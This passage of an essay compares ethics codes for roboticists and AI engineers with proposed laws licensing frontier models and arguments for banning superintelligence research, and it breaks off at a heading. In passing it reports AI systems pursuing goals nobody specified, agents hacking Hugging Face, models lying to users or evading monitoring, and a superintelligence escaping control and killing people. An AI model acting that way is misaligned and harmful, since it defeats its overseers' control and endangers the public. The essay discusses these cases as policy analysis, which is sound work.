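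The British principles make the same assumption openly. In September 2010, two UK research councils brought together people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences. One of the councils was the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), and the group's five rules carry its name. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, reprint the rules, which first appeared online in 2011. The group wrote them for the people who design, sell and use robots and not, like Asimov's laws, for the robots themselves. Under the five rules:

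- nobody should design a robot solely or primarily to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security;
- robots should comply with existing law as far as practicable, including the law on privacy;
- makers should use processes that assure a robot's safety and security, as for other products;
- robots should not deceive vulnerable users about being machines;
- it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot, perhaps from a register like the one for cars.

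The group did not intend these as "hard-and-fast laws" and set no penalty for breaking them, though the British Standards Institution later built them into its guide to the ethical design of robots.

Boden and colleagues describe robots as "just tools, designed to achieve goals and desires that humans specify", but the agent in the coin experiment had a goal that nobody specified. Somebody would still be legally responsible for a robot with the same fault, so the rule on responsibility still applies. However, a register helps people only once harm has begun, and it is useless in a disaster that leaves nobody to make a claim.

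The group said openly that it also wanted to protect robotics from its critics. One of its messages to roboticists is that "bad practice hurts us all", and the commentary warns against ending up like the scientists who work on genetically modified crops, whose statements in the press no longer had any effect. Wanting public trust gives engineers a reason to prevent accidents, but less reason to turn down dangerous work that the public never hears about.

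### Everyday harms and the "Terminator"

Laurel Riek, a roboticist, and Don Howard, a philosopher, presented *A Code of Ethics for the Human-Robot Interaction Profession* in 2014, when both were at the University of Notre Dame. They wrote it for everyone who brings robots into contact with people, including product managers and marketers, because most consumer robots in the United States went on sale with little or no ethical oversight. Their "Prime Directive" is respect for people, including their autonomy and their bodily and mental integrity. As far as feasible, a robot should behave at least as respectfully as a human would.

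The code then lists fifteen specific principles. Some concern people's feelings. For example, a child with autism may grow attached to a therapy robot and suffer when the research project ends and the robot is taken away, so Riek and Howard want researchers to plan for the parting. Other principles are technical, including calls for obvious kill switches, status indicators and a way to reconstruct how the robot reached a decision. None of the principles mentions weapons. The code also sets no penalty for violations, although Riek and Howard hoped that professional associations would endorse such a code.

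Riek and Howard deliberately left out scenarios like those of the "Terminator" films, arguing that dwelling on them draws attention away from challenges that are "more mundane but, therefore, more important". The practical point is fair, because an engineer designing a robot that lifts patients out of bed needs guidance on touch and privacy, and material on robot uprisings would not help. But being mundane does not make a problem more important. The importance of a danger depends on how bad it is as well as how often people meet it, and Riek and Howard did not compare the two kinds on that basis. They also excluded programs without bodies, such as automated stock traders, so their code would have been an odd place to deal with loss of control anyway.

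According to BioEdge, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, gave a talk called "How NOT to Build a Terminator" to a conference of humanoid roboticists in 2013. He told them that if they wanted to create a Terminator, they should keep doing what they were doing, because "you are creating component technologies for such a device". For example, a robot that has been taught to climb stairs in a hospital can also climb them in a war. On Arkin's view, everyday work can be an early stage of the research that produces a Terminator, and a code that covers only everyday uses will miss that connection.

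### Rules about weapons

The robotics codes that restrict weapons differ over who may have them. Boden and colleagues added the exception for national security to a rule they called essential if the public was to accept robots as safe. They admitted that the rule would cost companies some business. They also removed a phrase that would have let owners build "self-defence" into a robot, such as a device that gives thieves an electric shock, so a shopkeeper may not arm a robot even though an army may.

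Bristol Robotics Laboratory's *Code of Conduct on Applications of Robotics* has no such exception. The laboratory will not support work whose purpose is to harm humans "for any reason", and it expressly includes robotic weapons and their autonomous deployment. This is an organisational code in Davis's sense, so it governs one laboratory. The laboratory promises members that nobody will oblige them to take part in any particular project or put them at a disadvantage for their choices, and it asks them to report their research to its board. The code states no penalty, but the laboratory can enforce the rule internally by withholding staff and equipment, which people who write a general code cannot do.

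In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics, with a code of ethical conduct for robotics engineers in the annex. Most press coverage focused on the resolution's discussion of legal personhood for robots. Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017) described this as regrettable and called the code the most important of the recommendations. The voluntary code tells engineers to do no harm, follow the precautionary principle and make a robot's actions reversible where they can. Two accompanying "licences", which are lists of duties, ask designers to provide kill switches and forbid users to turn a robot into a weapon. The ban covers a buyer who bolts a gun onto a robot but not a company that designs an armed robot. The resolution had no legal force. It mentions the possibility that AI will one day surpass human intellectual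 capacity, but the engineers' code includes no duty concerning it.

### Codes for AI engineers

The Asilomar AI Principles address the subject that Riek and Howard put aside. The Future of Life Institute drew up the 23 principles at a conference in January 2017, held at the Californian site where biologists had discussed the risks of DNA research in 1975. Researchers and members of the public could sign the principles, but nothing else binds anyone to follow them. One principle requires planning and mitigation for the risks of AI, especially catastrophic or existential ones, in proportion to their expected impact. Another requires strict safety and control measures for AI systems that could rapidly increase in quality or number by improving or copying themselves.

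"Expected impact" means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of eight million deaths, far more than household robots are likely to cause by accident. Anyone who accepts the principle and a probability close to that must put catastrophe ahead of the everyday harms in Riek and Howard's code. Someone who thinks the probability is practically zero can accept the same principle and do nothing, so signatories can still disagree about what work the principle requires.

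The principles forbid very little. They allow self-improving systems under strict measures, and they allow superintelligence as long as its builders serve widely shared ethical ideals and the benefit of all humanity. They don't specify who decides whether the measures are strict enough. Most sentences in the extracts Robohub reprints describe how AI systems should be, for example safe, secure and aligned with human values. Only one concerns the people who design and build these systems. It gives them a "responsibility and opportunity" to shape the moral consequences of their work, but the extracts offer no guidance on whether to resign from a project.

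The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals, revised its Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct in 2018. The ACM treats violations as inconsistent with membership and can discipline members who commit them. None of the robotics codes carries as strong a penalty, though programmers don't need to be ACM members to get a job. Under the code, members must avoid harm and report signs of risk, and may need to blow the whistle if their superiors do nothing. The code does not mention human extinction or superintelligence, but it requires extraordinary care with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, members must either reassess them frequently while people use it or not deploy it. That is arguably a tougher rule for frontier models than anything in the Asilomar Principles. However, it applies to deployment,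 and a model can do damage while its makers are still testing it.

The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence adopted guidelines for its members in 2017, which Robohub gives in abridged form. Members must not use AI with the intention of harming others, and they acknowledge a responsibility for "keeping AI under control". The guidelines end with a clause requiring an AI system to follow the same rules if it is to become "a member or a quasi-member of society".

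Companies also write codes, and they can change them. Google's 2018 AI principles listed applications that the company would not pursue, including weapons. Google removed the list in February 2025. No professional body had a say, because a company sets the terms of the code that governs its staff.

The main recent text among roboticists is a roadmap, not a code. In *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues (2025) report on a 2023 seminar of roboticists, philosophers and social scientists at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. They want an independent organisation to check every prototype before release by testing it under normal and abnormal conditions and reviewing its software and risk assessment. They also make designers accountable for why, where and by whom a robot should be created at all, a question that older codes mostly skip. They mention loss of control as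 a long-term concern about artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities comparable to or beyond those of humans), and they distinguish it from the physical safety that roboticists traditionally deal with. They also warn that a security breach in robots that run on general-purpose AI could lead to loss of control, but here they mean control of the robot. *A Road Map for Responsible Robotics*, a summary for general readers by Moon, Cunha and colleagues, lists a system for reporting irresponsible incidents among the things the field still lacks.

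The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lists loss of control among the risks that makers of the most advanced models must assess. The code is voluntary, but companies sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, so the pressure to sign comes from the law rather than the profession.

| Text | Whom it addresses | Weapons | Danger to humanity as a whole | Sanction |
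|---|---|---|---|---|
| EURON roadmap, Veruggio | Designers, makers and users of robots | Debate and monitoring | Military researchers should watch for threats | None |
| WPI students' code, Ingram and colleagues | Robotics engineers | Engineers answer for all uses | No specific rule | None |
| EPSRC principles, Boden and colleagues | Designers, sellers and users | No, except for national security | No rule | None |
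| Human-robot interaction code, Riek and Howard | Researchers, engineers, managers, marketers | No rule | Left out on purpose | None |
| CERNA advice, Grinbaum and colleagues | Researchers during a project | Study the risks | No rule | None |
| European Parliament code | Robotics engineers | Users may not convert robots into weapons | Precaution in general | None |
| Non-lethality rule, Bristol Robotics Laboratory | One laboratory | No, for any reason | No rule | None stated |
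| Asilomar Principles | Signatories | Avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons | Plan in proportion to expected impact | None |
| ACM Code | ACM members | No specific rule | No rule by name; limits on unpredictable systems | Discipline, up to loss of membership |
| Dagstuhl roadmap, Araiza-Illan and colleagues | Researchers, companies, governments | No specific rule | Brief mention | None |

### A rifle mount on a walking robot

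Suppose a defence ministry approaches a university laboratory that has built a four-legged robot. The ministry wants a general-purpose AI model on board, so that soldiers can give the robot spoken orders, and a mount on its back that fits a rifle. The robot will patrol a base on the edge of a town.

If the laboratory follows Bristol's rule, it refuses the rifle, whatever the ministry's reasons. The ministry might then drop the word "rifle" from the contract and ask for a mount that could hold a camera, a floodlight or something else. The rule depends on the purpose of the work, so the board would have to decide whether to believe the ministry. The board has no such difficulty with the AI model, because the code sets no limit on the autonomy of a robot that isn't meant to hurt anyone.

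The EPSRC principles would allow the ministry's armed robot, since the ministry can appeal to national security, but not the same order from a private security firm, at least if the robot was mainly a weapon. The firm might reply that a walking robot with a mount is a multi-use tool, and Boden and colleagues do compare robots to knives and to the guns that farmers use against pests. The principles also require the laboratory to use processes that assure the AI model's safety and security. If no known test can show how a general-purpose model will behave with a rifle in a crowded street, that could be grounds for refusal. But the group was thinking of the kind of standards that already cover toys and household appliances, and the principles do not specify how much assurance is enough for an armed machine.

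Two honest laboratories could apply Riek and Howard's code and reach opposite answers about the rifle. Respect for bodily integrity seems to rule it out, but the robot has to be only as respectful as a human would be in its place, and a human sentry may sometimes lawfully shoot. The code is much stricter than the other two about the AI model. A robot's decision paths "must be re-constructible" for use in court, and this rule lacks the allowance for "reasonable design objectives" that several of the code's other rules include. A large AI model computes its output from billions of numbers learned in training. Engineers can log what the camera saw and which commands the robot carried out, but they usually cannot reconstruct why the model chose one command over another. If the rule requires the reasons as well as the log, the laboratory cannot install the model even in an unarmed robot. The kill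 switch requirement is easier to avoid, since the ministry can object that an enemy might reach an obvious switch.

None of the three robotics codes requires the laboratory to ask how many robots the ministry will buy. One faulty robot endangers the town, but ten thousand robots running the same model could all fail on the same day or obey the same intruder. The Asilomar Principles would require the laboratory to plan for that risk in proportion to the expected harm, but not to turn down the contract. The robotics codes don't cover the company that trained the model unless it also helps to build the robot, and its engineers may never hear about the rifle.

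## The case for limits set and enforced by law

If a laboratory refuses to put a rifle on its robot, a defence ministry can hire another laboratory. A law can prevent this because it also binds people who never accepted a voluntary code of conduct. Advocates of legal limits would still let engineers build AI and robots within those limits. In 2026, most of their proposals concerned the companies that train frontier models, and some of the advocates ran those companies.

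### Why competitors ask for a common rule

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that rather than a pause, they wanted the option of slowing down later.

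Supporters of legal limits turned to the government because of competition. Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to race ahead or wait for safety research. Each would most like to race while the other waits, because it would win the market. Each would rather both waited than both raced, since racing is dangerous. The worst outcome for either is to wait while the other races. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both race, although both would have preferred to wait together. A law that penalizes racing heavily enough makes waiting the better choice for both, and neither company loses customers by obeying.

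The companies may be more cautious than this. If each would rather wait together than win alone, it needs only to know that its rival is waiting too, and inspectors could confirm that without any power to punish. The appeal doesn't show which description is right, because signing a statement that asks nobody to slow down takes little commitment.

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He had changed his mind because AI was now speeding up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement) and because the agents that hacked Hugging Face had shown what a more capable swarm might do. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

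Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators nearly as much access as employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the governments of those countries would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He warned that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" without government support. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so even companies that trusted one another might need permission to slow down together. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that rivals including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal.

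### What Anthropic delayed

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) described what Anthropic had done without waiting for a law. The company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. As an experiment, it would keep each new model that advanced the frontier out of capabilities research for 14 days.

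According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since research continues in the meantime. Both can be right, because Amodei was judging how far the delay would set Anthropic back against its competitors, while the forecasters were estimating how much time it would give everybody else. If a six-week delay at one company gives the world only a few days, there is little reason to rely on companies slowing down one at a time.

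The forecasters expected more from waiting periods. They estimated that the 14-day rule, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which they thought would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide distributions, from a model of a process that nobody has observed. Lifland favours a full pause, so he may be inclined to find smaller measures inadequate.

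Outsiders cannot check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough. The blog still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned one of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic kept selling new models and released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Its competitors also continued, with Google releasing four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

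Amodei himself concluded that self-regulation is not enough. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports his argument that one company ignoring the rules could endanger the public, so compliance should be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine.

### How approval would work

Approval regulation can require permission to train a model, use it inside the company or release it. The law first has to define which systems need permission, based on the amount of computing used in training, cost, revenue or what a model can do. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), would cover a system only if its training cost over $100 million in computing and an operator had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A small firm that makes household robots would be exempt. Under Representative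 Pramila Jayapal's proposal to license whole companies, the same firm might not know whether it needed a license, because her framework does not define "AI company", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

Amodei would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would then check whether the model could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and whether it might escape control. It is hard to decide what should count as passing. No known test can prove that a model will never misbehave, so a regulator who demanded proof of safety might approve nothing. But a model that passes a fixed list of tests may still be dangerous in a way the list doesn't cover. Lifland thinks disputed judgements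 are unavoidable given the present state of risk assessment, but he would still give the government power to make them because he trusts the companies less.

Officials can test the model themselves, or they can rely on private organisations to test it and keep the final decision. Private testers may have more expertise, but those chosen and paid by developers have a reason to be lenient.

A developer whose application was refused could fix the model and reapply, or challenge the decision. Amodei wants the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as release, under a defined procedure that prevents secret or arbitrary decisions. The Kill Switch Act would fine companies up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The lower fine adds up to $180 million over 90 days, less than twice the computing cost of the cheapest system the act would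 cover. A company that expected a model to earn billions might pay the fine rather than comply.

An approval rule that covers only release would not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, probably would not either, because it applies only to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing.

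### Three bills and the laws already in force

The US government already exercises a kind of approval over AI models without a statute. According to Nolan, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar abilities. The government published few rules for such decisions. Kapoor and Narayanan had objected to restrictions that bypass normal lawmaking, as these did. Defenders of engineering freedom might therefore be better off with a licensing law, since a statute can set public criteria and deadlines.

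In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared three proposals before Congress on 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have experts evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Representative Lori Trahan is revising a version she wrote with Jay Obernolte, a Republican who has not joined the new one. The original would have stopped states from adding certain duties. The revision would also make companies disclose and audit their use of AI to build new AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

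Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a true licensing bill that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent organisations for testing. Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement of the bill on 3 December.

The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which partly answers the complaint that ordinary law covers only misuse by customers. The three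 sponsors, who include the Republican Celeste Maloy, also promise civil penalties and emergency powers in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

None of these proposals is law, and any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but ending debate in the Senate would normally take four Republican votes as well. Overriding a presidential veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry and prefers "self-policing".

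The enacted state laws that Tam summarises in *United States* require less, and none makes a developer wait for permission. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers since January 2026 to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

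The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. A company may release a model without approval, but the Commission can later restrict or recall it. The Act exempts systems built only for scientific research.

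| Measure | State in early December 2026 | Main duty | Can officials stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed; under revision | Independent evaluation, disclosure | Yes, if dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed on 3 December | Approval before release | Yes, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Tests before internal use and release; federal safety standards | Yes, including by emergency order |
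| SB 53, California | In force | Published safety framework, incident reports | No approval needed |
| RAISE Act, New York | In force from January 2027 | Safety framework, incident reports | No approval needed |
| AI Act, European Union | In force for general-purpose models | Risk assessment, incident reports | After release, by restriction or recall |

### Why counting operations misses capable models

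SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and New York uses the same figure. Legislators chose this measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. The threshold also exempts small companies, which cannot afford that much computing.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Figures that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, published in December 2026 undermine this threshold. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many took far fewer (IT之家, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, in Chinese). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the count includes the later stages of training. A reply to that post points out that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed the threshold.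 If so, the law covers the company, but Anthropic can release other very capable models without the report that SB 53 requires for a new frontier model.

IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said the figure had misled people because much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, not just more computing. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers, which is also the level at which the EU presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he believes it trains more efficiently.

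Lowering the threshold helps for a while. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years, so a threshold ten times lower would stay effective for roughly two more years, or less if AI systems speed up the search for better methods. A threshold based on cost has the same weakness, because a method that needs less computing is also cheaper.

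Pachocki proposed that companies set limits by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but objected that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A limit on loss would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its more capable o3. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on an index of capabilities, while o3 had a worse loss, 0.902, and scored 149.

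IT之家 reports that Kaplan would combine several measures, including benchmarks of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and evidence of how much AI is speeding up research. These come closer to what worries legislators, but a regulator can apply most of them only once the model exists, when it may already have had a chance to do damage. A law could use the amount of computing power to decide which training runs inspectors watch, and tests of ability to decide what happens next. The threshold for inspection could then be low, since crossing it would not by itself stop anyone's work.

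### Large firms and the rules they help to write

Since Amodei's second essay, more people have taken up LeCun's fear that strict rules will favour large companies. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that regulating companies with large legal teams lets them write the rules and keep others out. Freedom Bunker also quotes Le Pogam's complaint that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but never discussed aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it.

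The usual reply is to exempt small firms. Amodei would apply his principles only to frontier companies, and according to Lawfare, he repeatedly asks legislators to reduce the burden on other companies. An exemption protects a start-up that builds a product on somebody else's model, but it does less for one that wants to train a better model than Anthropic's, because that start-up would have to meet the full requirements just as it became a serious competitor.

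The charge that companies shape the rules to suit themselves has better evidence behind it. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make blocking a dangerous model harder than before. In a later essay, Amodei asks for stronger powers and for a federal law that leaves states free to go further. The episode gives legislators a reason to be wary of company drafts, but it does not count against regulation itself, since the company was asking for too little of it.

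Companies can also weaken a strict law by complying only on paper. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone knows how to write a requirement that a reluctant company could not game. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and follows another in practice. Evaluators inside the company could compare the documents with what its engineers do, but he thinks companies have so far given evaluators less access than they promised.

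### Laws that arrive too late

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The SAFE AI Act shows how serious this slowness is. Most of its measures would begin 18 months after it became law, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. By Amodei's estimate, a swarm able to take over the internet could exist by September 2027. If he is right, most of the measures in the strongest bill in Congress would start too late to address the danger that prompted it.

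Its supporters can point to the emergency power to halt a model, which would take effect almost at once. Amodei proposes that companies agree on voluntary standards while legislators work, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. He and five other company heads signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September, and the White House has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. But until a law passes, this approach depends on companies restraining themselves, which competition is supposed to make impossible.

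A law can also be out of date by the time it takes effect, as with the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Legislators can avoid this by letting an agency change the details. Amodei would let a qualified agency lengthen the waiting period and choose the abilities that trigger a block. An agency with that much discretion can keep up with the technology, but it is the kind of regulator that Le Pogam fears. Courts, published reasons and a right of appeal would limit abuse but slow decisions.

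Trump objects that a law binding only American companies would let China win. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. They would have less to copy if American developers slowed down, so the United States could probably slow down somewhat and keep its lead. This supports a delay of months. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, and no national law could provide that much time without an agreement that countries can verify. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, also thinks a slowdown is not enough, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

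### What the public wants

If the public should decide how much risk engineers may take, its opinion should count when legal limits are set. Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll of US adults that the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research published in October. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. Roughly eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

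These answers show wide support for government action, but the reported questions did not mention licences, delays or their cost. About as many people cared about protecting workers as about human control, so some of those who think AI is moving too fast may want help with jobs more than a regulator for frontier models. About half also thought it highly important for the government to promote innovation. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters in the November elections said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. That question combined two issues, so a voter could have given this answer because of data centres' effect on electricity bills without wanting Congress to license AI models.

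## The case for prohibiting research that leads to superintelligence

A licensing law works only if officials can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Prohibitionists think officials cannot, and conclude that nobody should get a licence to build superintelligence. Many would also ban the research that leads to it. That ban would end the current work of thousands of AI researchers but would not affect most roboticists.

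### Giving up knowledge

In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the magazine *Wired*. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves. An engineered germ can go on spreading, and so could a robot that builds more robots, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Joy expected that by about 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought that might be enough to build a robot as intelligent as a person, which could then make improved copies of itself.

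Nuclear weapons required rare materials and a large industry, so governments had something physical to control. Joy thought small groups could misuse the newer technologies with little more than knowledge. He saw only one realistic remedy, "relinquishment", meaning "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He wanted inspections like those proposed for biological weapons, and a code of ethics like the Hippocratic oath for scientists and engineers.

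Joy was encouraged by the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. But American biologists went on studying dangerous germs afterwards, so the country kept most of the knowledge and gave up only one use of it. Joy also gave engineers no rule they could apply, so even a roboticist who agreed with the whole essay could not have worked out which project to drop.

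### The argument for a ban on research

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, gave the case for prohibition its present form in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by their MIRI colleagues Scher, Abecassis and others (2025), then set out the fullest plan for carrying it out. The argument has three premises: a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would be lethal, nobody can tell beforehand which step will produce it, and limiting computer chips alone would not work because better algorithms would make up for the lost computing power.

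The argument that superintelligence would be lethal starts from how engineers make AI models. Training sets the numbers inside a model, and nobody can give it a goal by editing them by hand. Scher and colleagues infer that a system far more capable than people could easily end up pursuing a goal its makers never chose. It might kill people to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of its other activities. They add that companies cannot yet stop their models from lying to users, or stop users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers, and that these problems should be easier than controlling a superintelligence. These failures show that present methods are unreliable, but they do not show that everyone would die. Scher and colleagues do not try to defend that claim in full, because they think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a ban.

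The claim about unpredictable steps rests on the fact that researchers find out what a model can do by training it and then testing it. In *Why a research ban?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI might need one more breakthrough, or five, before it can do AI research well enough to build smarter AI. A law that banned only the final step would work only if someone recognised that step in advance. Scher and colleagues would therefore stop research well before that step.

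The ban has to cover research because better algorithms reduce the computing needed to train an AI to a given level of ability. If that amount keeps falling to a third each year, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues cite, then in a little over four years a training run of 10²² operations will match one of 10²⁴ today. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can do 10²² operations in roughly a week. If the trend continued long enough, inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues say might be impossible and would be wrong in any case. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, a model design published in 2017, cut the computing needed about sevenfold by itself, which is roughly two years' progress at the usual rate.

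### Which premise each opponent rejects

LeCun trusts engineers to build in safeguards and rejects the claim that superintelligence would be lethal. He also believes that language models are a dead end, but this is a weak argument against prohibiting research. Scher and colleagues fear new methods at least as much as larger language models, because a different approach might need far less computing power and fall below every limit on chips.

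Narayanan and Kapoor reject the claim that nobody can see the dangerous step coming, because they think early failures will give warning. They also see the falling cost of training as a reason not to impose restrictions. Scher and colleagues see it as a reason to ban research into better training methods. They argue that such research causes most of the fall in cost, so a ban would slow the fall and keep the limits on chips workable for longer. Which side is right depends on whether a ban could stop the research.

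Amodei accepts that the danger is serious but thinks another year or two of safety research could greatly reduce it. Some of his colleagues hope that AI systems will do much of that research. Scher and colleagues object that an AI system too weak to be dangerous may also be too weak to solve the problem, while one strong enough to solve it may not be trustworthy. They allow that a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk, but they would still prepare for a pause of decades because nobody knows how hard the problem is.

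Sutton and de Garis could grant all three premises and still oppose the ban, because they do not think humanity must remain in charge. Sutton's belief that succession is inevitable has lost some support inside the industry. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has urged companies to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, though he did not call for a ban.

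Other opponents object to stopping because of what a rival country might do. Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence wins, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). RAND, an American research institute, has proposed a strategy that keeps more options open, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*. Because nobody knows how the next phase of AI will go, RAND wants the United States to invest now in being able to choose later, including in the technology to verify an agreement with other countries. A supporter of the ban could accept much of this. The disagreement is over whether companies should keep building more capable models in the meantime. If one of those models escapes control, every option RAND wants to preserve disappears.

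### From a six-month pause to a bill in Congress

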